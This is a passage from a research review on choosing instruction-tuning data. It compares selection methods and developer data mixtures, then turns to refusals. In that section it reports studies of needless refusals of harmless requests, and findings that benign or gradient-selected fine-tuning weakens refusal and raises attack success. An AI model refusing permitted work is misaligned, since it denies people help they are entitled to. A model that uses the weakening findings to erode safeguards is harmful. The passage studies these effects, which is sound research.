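In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), Han and Huang score an example by how much it helps a model with related examples when it appears in the prompt. They measure the help as a fall in the instruction-following difficulty ratio, which is high when the prompt does little to make a response predictable. For each candidate, they gather similar examples, sort them into clusters and take the most complex one from each. The candidate's influence is the average, over these related examples, of

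(1 − similarity)/2 × (ratio without the candidate − ratio with it)

Suppose a basil demonstration lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6 for both a question about mint and a question about lawns. If its similarity is 0.8 to the mint question and 0.4 to the lawn question, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the reduction for the lawn question counts three times as much. The method then works down the ranking and skips near-duplicates, as Deita does.

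Han and Huang selected 10% of two datasets and had a judge model compare each trained model with one trained on the whole dataset. A score of 1 means that wins and losses were equal:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | Mistral 7B, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deita | 1.076 | 1.099 | 1.114 | 1.140 |
| Highest difficulty ratio | 1.198 | 1.248 | 1.186 | 1.294 |
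| In-context influence | 1.215 | 1.261 | 1.169 | 1.308 |
| Influence, without clustering related examples | 1.140 | 1.181 | 1.132 | 1.204 |
| Influence, without skipping near-duplicates | 1.155 | 1.198 | 1.154 | 1.239 |

The full method beat the difficulty ratio in three of the four set-ups, each time by less than 0.02. Without either of its diversity steps, it did worse than the difficulty ratio in all four. Its advantage therefore depends on the diversity steps as much as on the influence score.

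The same study also found that difficult examples were unreliable demonstrations in a prompt. Only 10.1% of the most difficult tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 was also in the most influential tenth, which is what chance would produce, compared with 14.4% for WizardLM. Across the full datasets, the rank correlations between difficulty and influence were positive but moderate, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls the correlation negative. The two rules probably chose very different training sets, yet the resulting models scored almost the same, so it is hard to credit either difficulty or influence with the result.

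The main comparison has no random baseline, but a smaller comparison on medical questions does. In the smaller one, training on a selected 30% of the data gave scores 2.5 to 19.7 points higher than training on a random 30%. The largest gap needs some caution because, on that test, training on the random subset gave a score almost 26 points below training on the full dataset, an unusually large loss.

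*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had success with a nearly opposite rule, which selects examples whose responses become harder to predict when the prompt includes the most similar other example. Llama 2 7B did better when trained on the top 1% of Alpaca by this measure (520 examples) than on the whole dataset. In a separate test with the original LLaMA 7B, random subsets did worse than the full dataset. The researchers note that an example can score highly because nothing in the pool resembles it, so their rule also favours diversity.

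### Requests that a model answers in different ways

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, have the model answer each request five times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ. They represent every answer as an arrow of length one, pointing in a direction that depends on the model's internal activity. The score combines two quantities:

spread = 1 − (length of the average arrow)²

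shape = 1 − (share of the variation that lies along its main direction)

score = 0.6 × spread + 0.4 × shape

In a simplified case with four answers, if two arrows point north and two point south, the average arrow has length zero, so the spread is 1. All the variation lies along one line, so the shape is 0 and the score is 0.6. If the arrows point north, east, south and west, the spread is still 1, but the shape is 0.5 and the score is 0.8. To keep the subset varied, the method sorts the requests into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring requests from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size.

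With a budget of 10,000 examples, this method had the highest average in all six set-ups. The figures below are averages over reasoning, knowledge and coding tests and over five training runs:

| Model and pool | All data | Random | Best of seven earlier methods | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.15 | 46.06 | 49.39 | 50.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.55 | 48.03 | 50.35 | 51.73 |
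| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 40.22 | 38.65 | 44.30 | 45.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.02 | 66.76 | 68.05 | 69.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, WizardLM | 63.30 | 64.74 | 66.35 | 67.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CoT | 59.42 | 60.13 | 61.84 | 62.71 |

The seven earlier methods beat random selection in 28 of 42 comparisons. SCAR, the method based on consistent style, did so in four of six. With Qwen, random subsets also beat the full data in all three pools.

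In ablations with Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, selecting by spread alone scored 43.75 and by shape alone 43.88, both below random selection. With 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the average was between 45.23 and 46.23, about the same as random selection. Because the method needs such exact settings, some of its lead may come from tuning, although the same settings also gave the best results in the other five set-ups.

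The selected subset had more maths, more choices between fixed options, and less writing than the whole pool. The tests also favour maths and definite answers, so the mix of tasks could explain part of the gain. The score also depends only on the request and the model's own attempts, so it would be the same whether the demonstrated response was excellent or useless.

### Selection within task types

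Mirza and colleagues' method first sorts requests into seven types, such as maths, coding and factual questions. It predicts difficulty with a model trained on the results of 18 other models, and it measures quality differently for different types. A maths solution gets the score of its weakest step, while a coding answer loses points if a reviewing model would rewrite much of it. The overall score is

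preference = difficulty × quality

A very hard request with a poor response might score 0.18 (0.9 for difficulty × 0.2 for response quality), while a moderately hard request with a decent response might score 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The full method fixes the number of examples of each type and mostly picks the top example from each of many small clusters.

The researchers selected subsets of equal size by quality alone, difficulty alone, the product of the two, and the full method. They fine-tuned five models on each subset and gave them 13 tests. The full method had the highest average score, ahead of random selection, Deita, choosing the longest responses and training on the entire pool. It also beat the product of quality and difficulty, so its quotas and clusters appear to help. On tests scored by a judge model, it led on length-controlled AlpacaEval but only matched random selection on MT-bench.

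The advantage disappeared when two task types made up almost the whole pool. The quotas restored a balanced mix, but random selection still did just as well. Mirza and colleagues tried only one lopsided pool, so it's unclear how often rebalancing would fail to help.

### Choosing examples for a known target

Some methods begin with a few examples, called queries, of the task a developer cares about and search the pool for similar ones. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied separately how these methods represent examples and how they choose among them.

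The researchers compared three representations. The first comes from a general text-embedding model, and the second, RDS+, comes from the internal activity of the model they planned to train. The third, LESS, uses gradients, so two examples are close if training on them would change the model's weights in similar directions. For each representation, they divided the pool into ten bands by distance from the queries, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band.

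The loss on the queries rose consistently with distance only when distance was measured with gradients. With the other two representations, the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Gradient distance also predicted test scores on four of five tasks. But on four of the five tasks, the closest examples by text embedding gave better test scores than the closest by gradient, despite a higher loss on the queries. With newer models or a different pool, gradient distance still tracked the loss but predicted test scores less consistently.

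The selection rule also matters. A round-robin rule takes the nearest remaining example for each query in turn, so a developer with one query about basil and another about tax gets equal numbers of examples for each. A rule that takes the examples with the highest similarity to any query could select only examples about basil. This second rule did consistently worse on three of the five tasks, probably because it neglected some of the queries.

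### Random selection from very large pools

Many of these comparisons use pools of 50,000 to 200,000 examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) retested several methods on two pools of around a million or more. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers drew five random subsets for comparison. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A large and reliable advantage would probably have shown up, though the results don't prove that the methods were equal to chance. They also concluded that diversity mattered more than quality, and that filtering by length was a stable way to improve results.

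Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, worked with 5.8 million examples. They selected 326,000 for a mixture of seven tests, including AlpacaEval:

| Method | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to the pool | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 |
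| Highest difficulty ratio | 35.7 | 57.4 |
| Tülu 2, a mixture chosen by people | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| RDS+, with queries from the test tasks | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| RDS+, with queries from Arena-Hard | 50.4 | 59.4 |

Apart from RDS+, only one method based on text embeddings beat the balanced random sample. RDS+ had an advantage because its queries came from the same tasks as the tests, but it did almost as well when its queries were difficult user requests from Arena-Hard.

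The methods rank very differently on open-ended helpfulness, shown in the second column. Choosing by the difficulty ratio gave the lowest average but one of the highest AlpacaEval scores. Its average was low mostly because of SQuAD, a test of short answers about a passage, where it scored 17.0 against 87.9 for balanced random selection. Without SQuAD, the gap between the two methods' averages falls from 11.8 points to 1.9. Ivison and colleagues attribute the difficulty ratio's AlpacaEval score to a preference for data written by GPT models.

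Selecting for conversation can also harm other skills. When the researchers used Arena-Hard queries to select examples from the Tülu 3 pool, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on AlpacaEval than with balanced random selection (84.5 versus 72.4), but lower on average across all seven tests (67.3 versus 74.7).

Some methods also got worse as the pool grew. In tests that selected 10,000 examples for one task at a time, the difficulty ratio's average fell from 38.7 with a pool of 200,000 to 35.8 with the full 5.8 million, while RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5. A larger pool contains more examples that a flawed score wrongly ranks highly. Suppose 1% of the examples are faulty in a way that earns them top scores. A pool of 200,000 would contain 2,000 of these, a fifth of the 10,000 selected, while the full pool would contain 58,000, enough to fill the entire selection.

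Adding random examples can limit this damage. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares sets of only the highest-scoring examples with sets of the same size in which half the examples are chosen at random. The half-random sets worked better in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups.

### Why the contests disagree

One reason is that selection can help by removing bad examples, and a clean pool has few to remove. With Llama, selecting by answer divergence beat random selection by 6.5 points on CoT, which Li and colleagues describe as noisier, and by 3.7 to 4.8 on the other two pools. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the quarter of its reasoning examples with the best-structured solutions and predicted that training on them would beat training on a random quarter by more than two points. The average structure score was much higher in the selected set (0.836 against 0.587),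 but the models scored 69.5 and 69.0, a difference well within the noise.

The size of the budget matters as well. Nayak and colleagues found that targeted selection helped most with 500 examples and that random subsets often caught up by 10,000. They also proved a limit on how much the best targeted subset can reduce the loss compared with a random one. For a budget of B examples represented by d numbers each, the main part of the limit that depends on the budget is proportional to

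B^(−1/d)

If d is 3, increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 cuts this term by 63%. If d is 8,192, which is how many numbers the researchers used to represent each example, the same increase cuts it by only 0.04%. The theorem can therefore explain the shrinking advantage only if the examples vary in far fewer than 8,192 ways. It also assumes a simpler loss than a language model has.

The limit also includes the mismatch between the pool and the target, which doesn't shrink as the budget grows. This may be why RDS+ outperformed balanced random selection at every size Ivison and colleagues tried. Two sources dominated their pool, and even a sample with equal numbers from each source may not match the tests. When a pool already resembles the target, random selection produces a suitable mixture, which fits the evidence from Pandia and colleagues on coverage.

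Comparisons can also favour the method designed by the researchers who run them. Superfiltering, which uses a small model to compute the difficulty ratio, beat random selection in all six of Li and colleagues' set-ups. In *InstructDiff* (2026), it lost to random selection on both maths and general requests, while the paper's own method won both times. RDS+ won Ivison and colleagues' comparison but lost all eight comparisons with a new method in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026). Researchers usually know their own method best and may tune it more carefully, even when they run the others' published code. The pools, models and budgets also vary, which *Take the essence and discard the dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) identifies as an obstacle to comparing methods.

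### The cost of choosing

Random selection takes almost no compute, whereas most of these methods have to run a model on every example in the pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to read a token and 6N to train on it. They trained for two epochs, so each selected token took about 12N operations. By that estimate, reading all 5.8 million examples once takes as much compute as training on about 970,000 examples of average length. Choosing 10,000 examples would therefore take almost 100 times as much compute as training on them.

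Once they counted this compute, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worthwhile only for selecting about 326,000 examples or more. LESS needs much more compute because it calculates gradients for the whole pool three times, which was too much for them to run it on all 5.8 million examples. Yin and Rush similarly found in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* that many powerful methods are almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

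Developers can spend less on selection by using a smaller model to choose examples or by reusing one set of scores for several training runs. Nayak and colleagues found that a model with only 135 million weights could choose useful examples for a much larger one. In *Difficulty–Diversity Collaborative Filtering for Data-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hoang, Zhang and Lu (2026) use a small seed set to predict which questions in a much larger pool a model will answer correctly. They report performance comparable to training on the full pool while spending 100 to 200 times less on labelling.

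## What developers of released models report

Developers of some released models also publish technical reports on how they assembled their demonstrations. The reports on Beam, Nemotron-Cascade 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 describe choosing demonstrations mainly by source. The developers decided how much conversation, mathematics, coding and safety data to include, then filtered each part. These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but they show whether a source or filter helped only when the developer also trained a model without it.

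### How Reflection built Beam's demonstrations

The company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained one copy for coding and other long tasks and another for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, then merged the two. Each copy went through a short SFT phase followed by reinforcement learning. The second copy's demonstrations came from these sources:

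| Demonstrations | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, science and similar tasks, shared with the first copy | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Working with a user and tools | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Conversations of several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Following instructions over several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Knowing when to say "I don't know" | 0.91% | 0.03% |
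| Model identity | 0.48% | 0.01% |

The conversations started from prompts in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot. A simulated user wrote the follow-up messages, and each conversation ran for 1 to 32 turns. Many WildChat prompts follow the same template, so Reflection kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. It also cut a conversation off when a response repeated an earlier one word for word, or when a judge model found a follow-up message unnecessary.

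Reflection also filtered out responses containing guesses and kept ones that stated the uncertainty. For example, if a user asks whether tonight will be too cold for a basil plant on the balcony and the model has no access to a forecast, a response that invents a temperature would teach the model to make things up. The cap and the filters are sensible, but Reflection gives no scores for a model trained without them.

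For factual questions, Reflection needed demonstrations that matched Beam's own knowledge, because another model's responses would have shown the limits of that model's knowledge instead. Reflection sampled an earlier version of Beam 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. If the model mostly declined to answer and was otherwise wrong, Reflection used one of its refusals to guess as a demonstration. If it was mostly right and otherwise declined, Reflection used a correct answer. About two-thirds of this set, or 0.6% of all the examples, showed the model declining.

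Successive versions of the SFT data, including one with responses written by the model itself, raised Beam's win rate against a fixed competitor from about 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning. Several things changed between versions, so the gain can't be attributed only to the model writing its own responses. Reflection also rewrote the reasoning in its conversations to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the score at first, but the model then improved much faster during reinforcement learning.

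Some of the tool-use tasks required the model to ask users for missing information, and training on them led it to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection reduced this habit with penalties during reinforcement learning.

### Two other recipes

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of demonstrations for a much smaller model, with 30 billion weights. The listed sizes add up to roughly 26 million examples, including more than 10 million conversations. Other models wrote most of the responses. For about 700,000 conversations, one copy of GPT-OSS-120B played the user and another played the assistant.

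*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday requests, was trained on 2.15 million demonstrations, about 14% of which used WildChat prompts.

The developers devoted very different shares of their data to safety. Safety data made up 5.1% of the examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, 1.6% for Beam's second copy and about 0.015% (4,000 examples) for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Safety data can include helpful answers to harmless requests, so these figures are not the shares of refusals.

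Yang and colleagues at Nvidia compared SFT on one kind of software-engineering data with SFT on two. In the first kind, the model works as an agent on a whole task, and in the second it practises separate steps such as locating a bug. Training on the first kind alone solved 48.9% of problems at the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Adding the second kind raised this to 49.9%, and the success rate within four attempts rose from 62.8% to 65.2%. The gains are small and could come from having more data.

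### Leaving out one source

For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its full data mixture and then on versions that each left out one source. One source, the persona data, consisted of synthetic prompts for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, each written from the point of view of an invented person.

| Training data | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Safety |
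|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 95.2 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 93.9 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 93.5 |

Each data source mostly affected the skill it was meant to teach. Leaving out the real conversations lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by about 40%. Leaving out the persona data lowered its score for following checkable instructions by 19 points but slightly raised its AlpacaEval score. Without the maths data, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 64.1% on school maths and from 31.5% to 23.5% on competition maths.

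Removing the safety data lowered the average most, but about three-quarters of that drop came from the safety score. The AlpacaEval score didn't change, so the safety data didn't measurably reduce helpfulness in this mixture. Chance is unlikely to explain the drops in the average, because five runs on essentially the same mixture with different random seeds all averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. The 70-billion-weight version varied more, from 70.0 to 72.6 over three seeds, so random variation could easily hide an effect of one or two points in a single run at that size.

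*Olmo 3* instead started with a base set of 100,000 examples and added as many as 100,000 more from one source at a time. It did this for both the Instruct model and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Source added | Instruct, AlpacaEval | Instruct, IFEval | Think, AlpacaEval | Think, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 61.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| WildChat (for Think, also OpenAssistant) | 19.2 | 59.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
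| Precise instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Aya (many languages) | 4.9 | 60.3 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Science | 6.8 | 57.3 | | |
| Mathematics | 5.4 | 54.0 | | |
| Code | 5.8 | 57.3 | | |
| Flan (older language tasks) | 5.8 | 60.3 | | |
| Synthetic-2 (problems with verified solutions) | | | 26.9 | 53.4 |

The additions also made the training sets larger, but size alone can't explain the results of the Instruct experiment, where WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score by 13.4 points and each of the other seven sources changed it by a point or less.

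The Think results show that a source's value depends on what the set already contains. The Think base set came from a collection of maths, coding and science problems, and every addition raised the AlpacaEval score, even the safety data. The Instruct base set was already a general mixture, so safety data added little to its AlpacaEval score. Safety data also lowered the score on a short coding test from 23.2 to 14.0, though adding precise instructions lowered it by almost as much. When the researchers replaced the code in the Think base set, the average score on nine tests fell from 39.2 to 34.5 with one replacement collection and 36.9 with another.

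Real conversations improved AlpacaEval scores in three separate experiments, but it's less clear that the prompts explain the whole improvement. AlpacaEval's requests are more like WildChat's than like maths problems, and GPT models wrote many of the WildChat responses, which a GPT judge may favour. An experiment in which the same writer responded to both real and synthetic prompts would help to separate these explanations.

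### Helping and refusing

A refusal is also a demonstration, and a model can learn the wrong rule from it. If every training request that contains the word "kill" gets a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill aphids on a basil plant. Developers try to prevent this by adding harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. *Tülu 3* reports that such pairs helped reduce needless refusals but gives no figures. Beam's safety data also includes them. Reflection repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and added those prompts to the next round.

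Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, measured how badly training can go wrong when harmful and harmless requests are out of balance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised as role-play or translation. Some versions of the training data also included harmless requests in the same disguises, so that the disguise alone did not indicate whether to refuse.

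| Training | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Plain refusal training | 36.0% | 78.9% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| The same, then a stage with undisguised harmless requests | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Shared disguises with a consistency objective | 46.7% | 17.4% |

In the third row, harmless requests made up 61% of the training examples, but the model still refused most of the harmless requests in the test. Matching the examples was not enough. The consistency objective, in the last row, changes the loss as well. Just before the model answers, the software calculates

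s = (highest raw score of any refusal word) − (highest raw score of any answering word)

It does this for three disguised versions of the same request and adds a penalty equal to the variance of the three values. A second penalty pushes their average above zero for a harmful request and below zero for a harmless one. For example, if a harmless request has values of −2, −1 and 3, the average is 0 and the variance is 4.67, so training pushes the model to treat the versions alike and to lean towards answering all of them.

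The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a test designed to provoke needless refusals. On XSTest, another test of harmless requests, plain refusal training raised refusals only from 10.7% to 14.4%. The remedy was less successful with a Llama model. That model's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 30.9% to 38.9% with the remedy, and to 75.4% with plain refusal training.

In short fine-tuning runs on sets made almost entirely of safety data, refusals are a large share of the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) added general requests to its safety data for this reason. Without them, nearly all the short task requests in the set would have led to refusals.

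Training only on helpful answers can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning seven chat models on ordinary datasets. Alpaca, a general instruction set, weakened refusal in all 21 runs that trained a small set of added weights, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. Dolly, another general instruction set, had the same median effect. Most datasets for a single task, such as school maths, changed compliance by only a few points. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

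Some helpful examples make a model more vulnerable to attack than others. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised it to 13%. The chosen examples included unusually many lists, bullet points and maths questions.

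Reddy and colleagues used this finding to filter training data. They scored all 939,343 Tülu 3 demonstrations by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% harder to attack with automatically generated text and largely kept their other abilities. Recurring patterns in the removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as a story, which a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to catch.

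Which model writes the responses can also affect the balance between usefulness and safety. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), replacing Qwen3-4B's own SFT responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6's raised Qwen3-4B's usefulness score from 63.7% to 69.0%, but also raised the attack success rate from 11.4% to 26.2%.

The effect of including refusals depends on which requests are refused, what else is in the training set and the model itself, so these results don't establish one safe percentage of refusals. When Reflection increased the size of Beam's second copy from 100 billion to 501 billion weights with the same training data, needless refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

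### What later training does to the lesson

SFT is usually followed by preference training, reinforcement learning or both, so a released model's behaviour is weak evidence about its demonstrations. The scores in *Olmo 3* for the 32-billion-weight Instruct model show how much can change:

| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
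| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, about twice the gain from adding WildChat in the smaller SFT experiment. When the researchers continued reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think 32B, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its AlpacaEval score fell by five points.

Reinforcement learning made the second copy of Beam 8.3% more likely to refuse harmful requests than it was after SFT, but also 10.5% less likely to answer harmless ones. Merging the two copies partly reversed both changes, lowering the first rate by 4.4% and raising the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model was 3.5% more likely to refuse harmful requests than after SFT and 1.6% less likely to answer harmless ones. In Reflection's own test, the final model refused 88.9% of harmful requests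 and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

SFT still affects what reinforcement learning can do. Reflection models the change in a behaviour's log-odds, L, as

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, g is how much better than the alternatives the reward rates it, and κη is a constant fitted to one training run. If no responses show the behaviour, π is zero and nothing changes. At 1%, π(1 − π) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the log-odds of the common behaviour move about 25 times as fast. This is why Reflection included a few demonstrations of declining to guess, which Beam rarely did by itself. A related equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

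A small source can therefore matter more than its share of the mixture suggests, but an ablation that stops after SFT would not show this. Published ablations of any kind are scarce. Reflection gives no leave-one-out scores for the mixture in its table, and *Made in Hungary* (2026) notes that three reports on Hungarian language models include no experiments to justify their data mixtures. Other researchers can fill some of these gaps when developers release enough material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with the data mixtures, the training code and a copy of the model from every major stage, so they could remove one source from the SFT data and check whether any difference remains after reinforcement learning.
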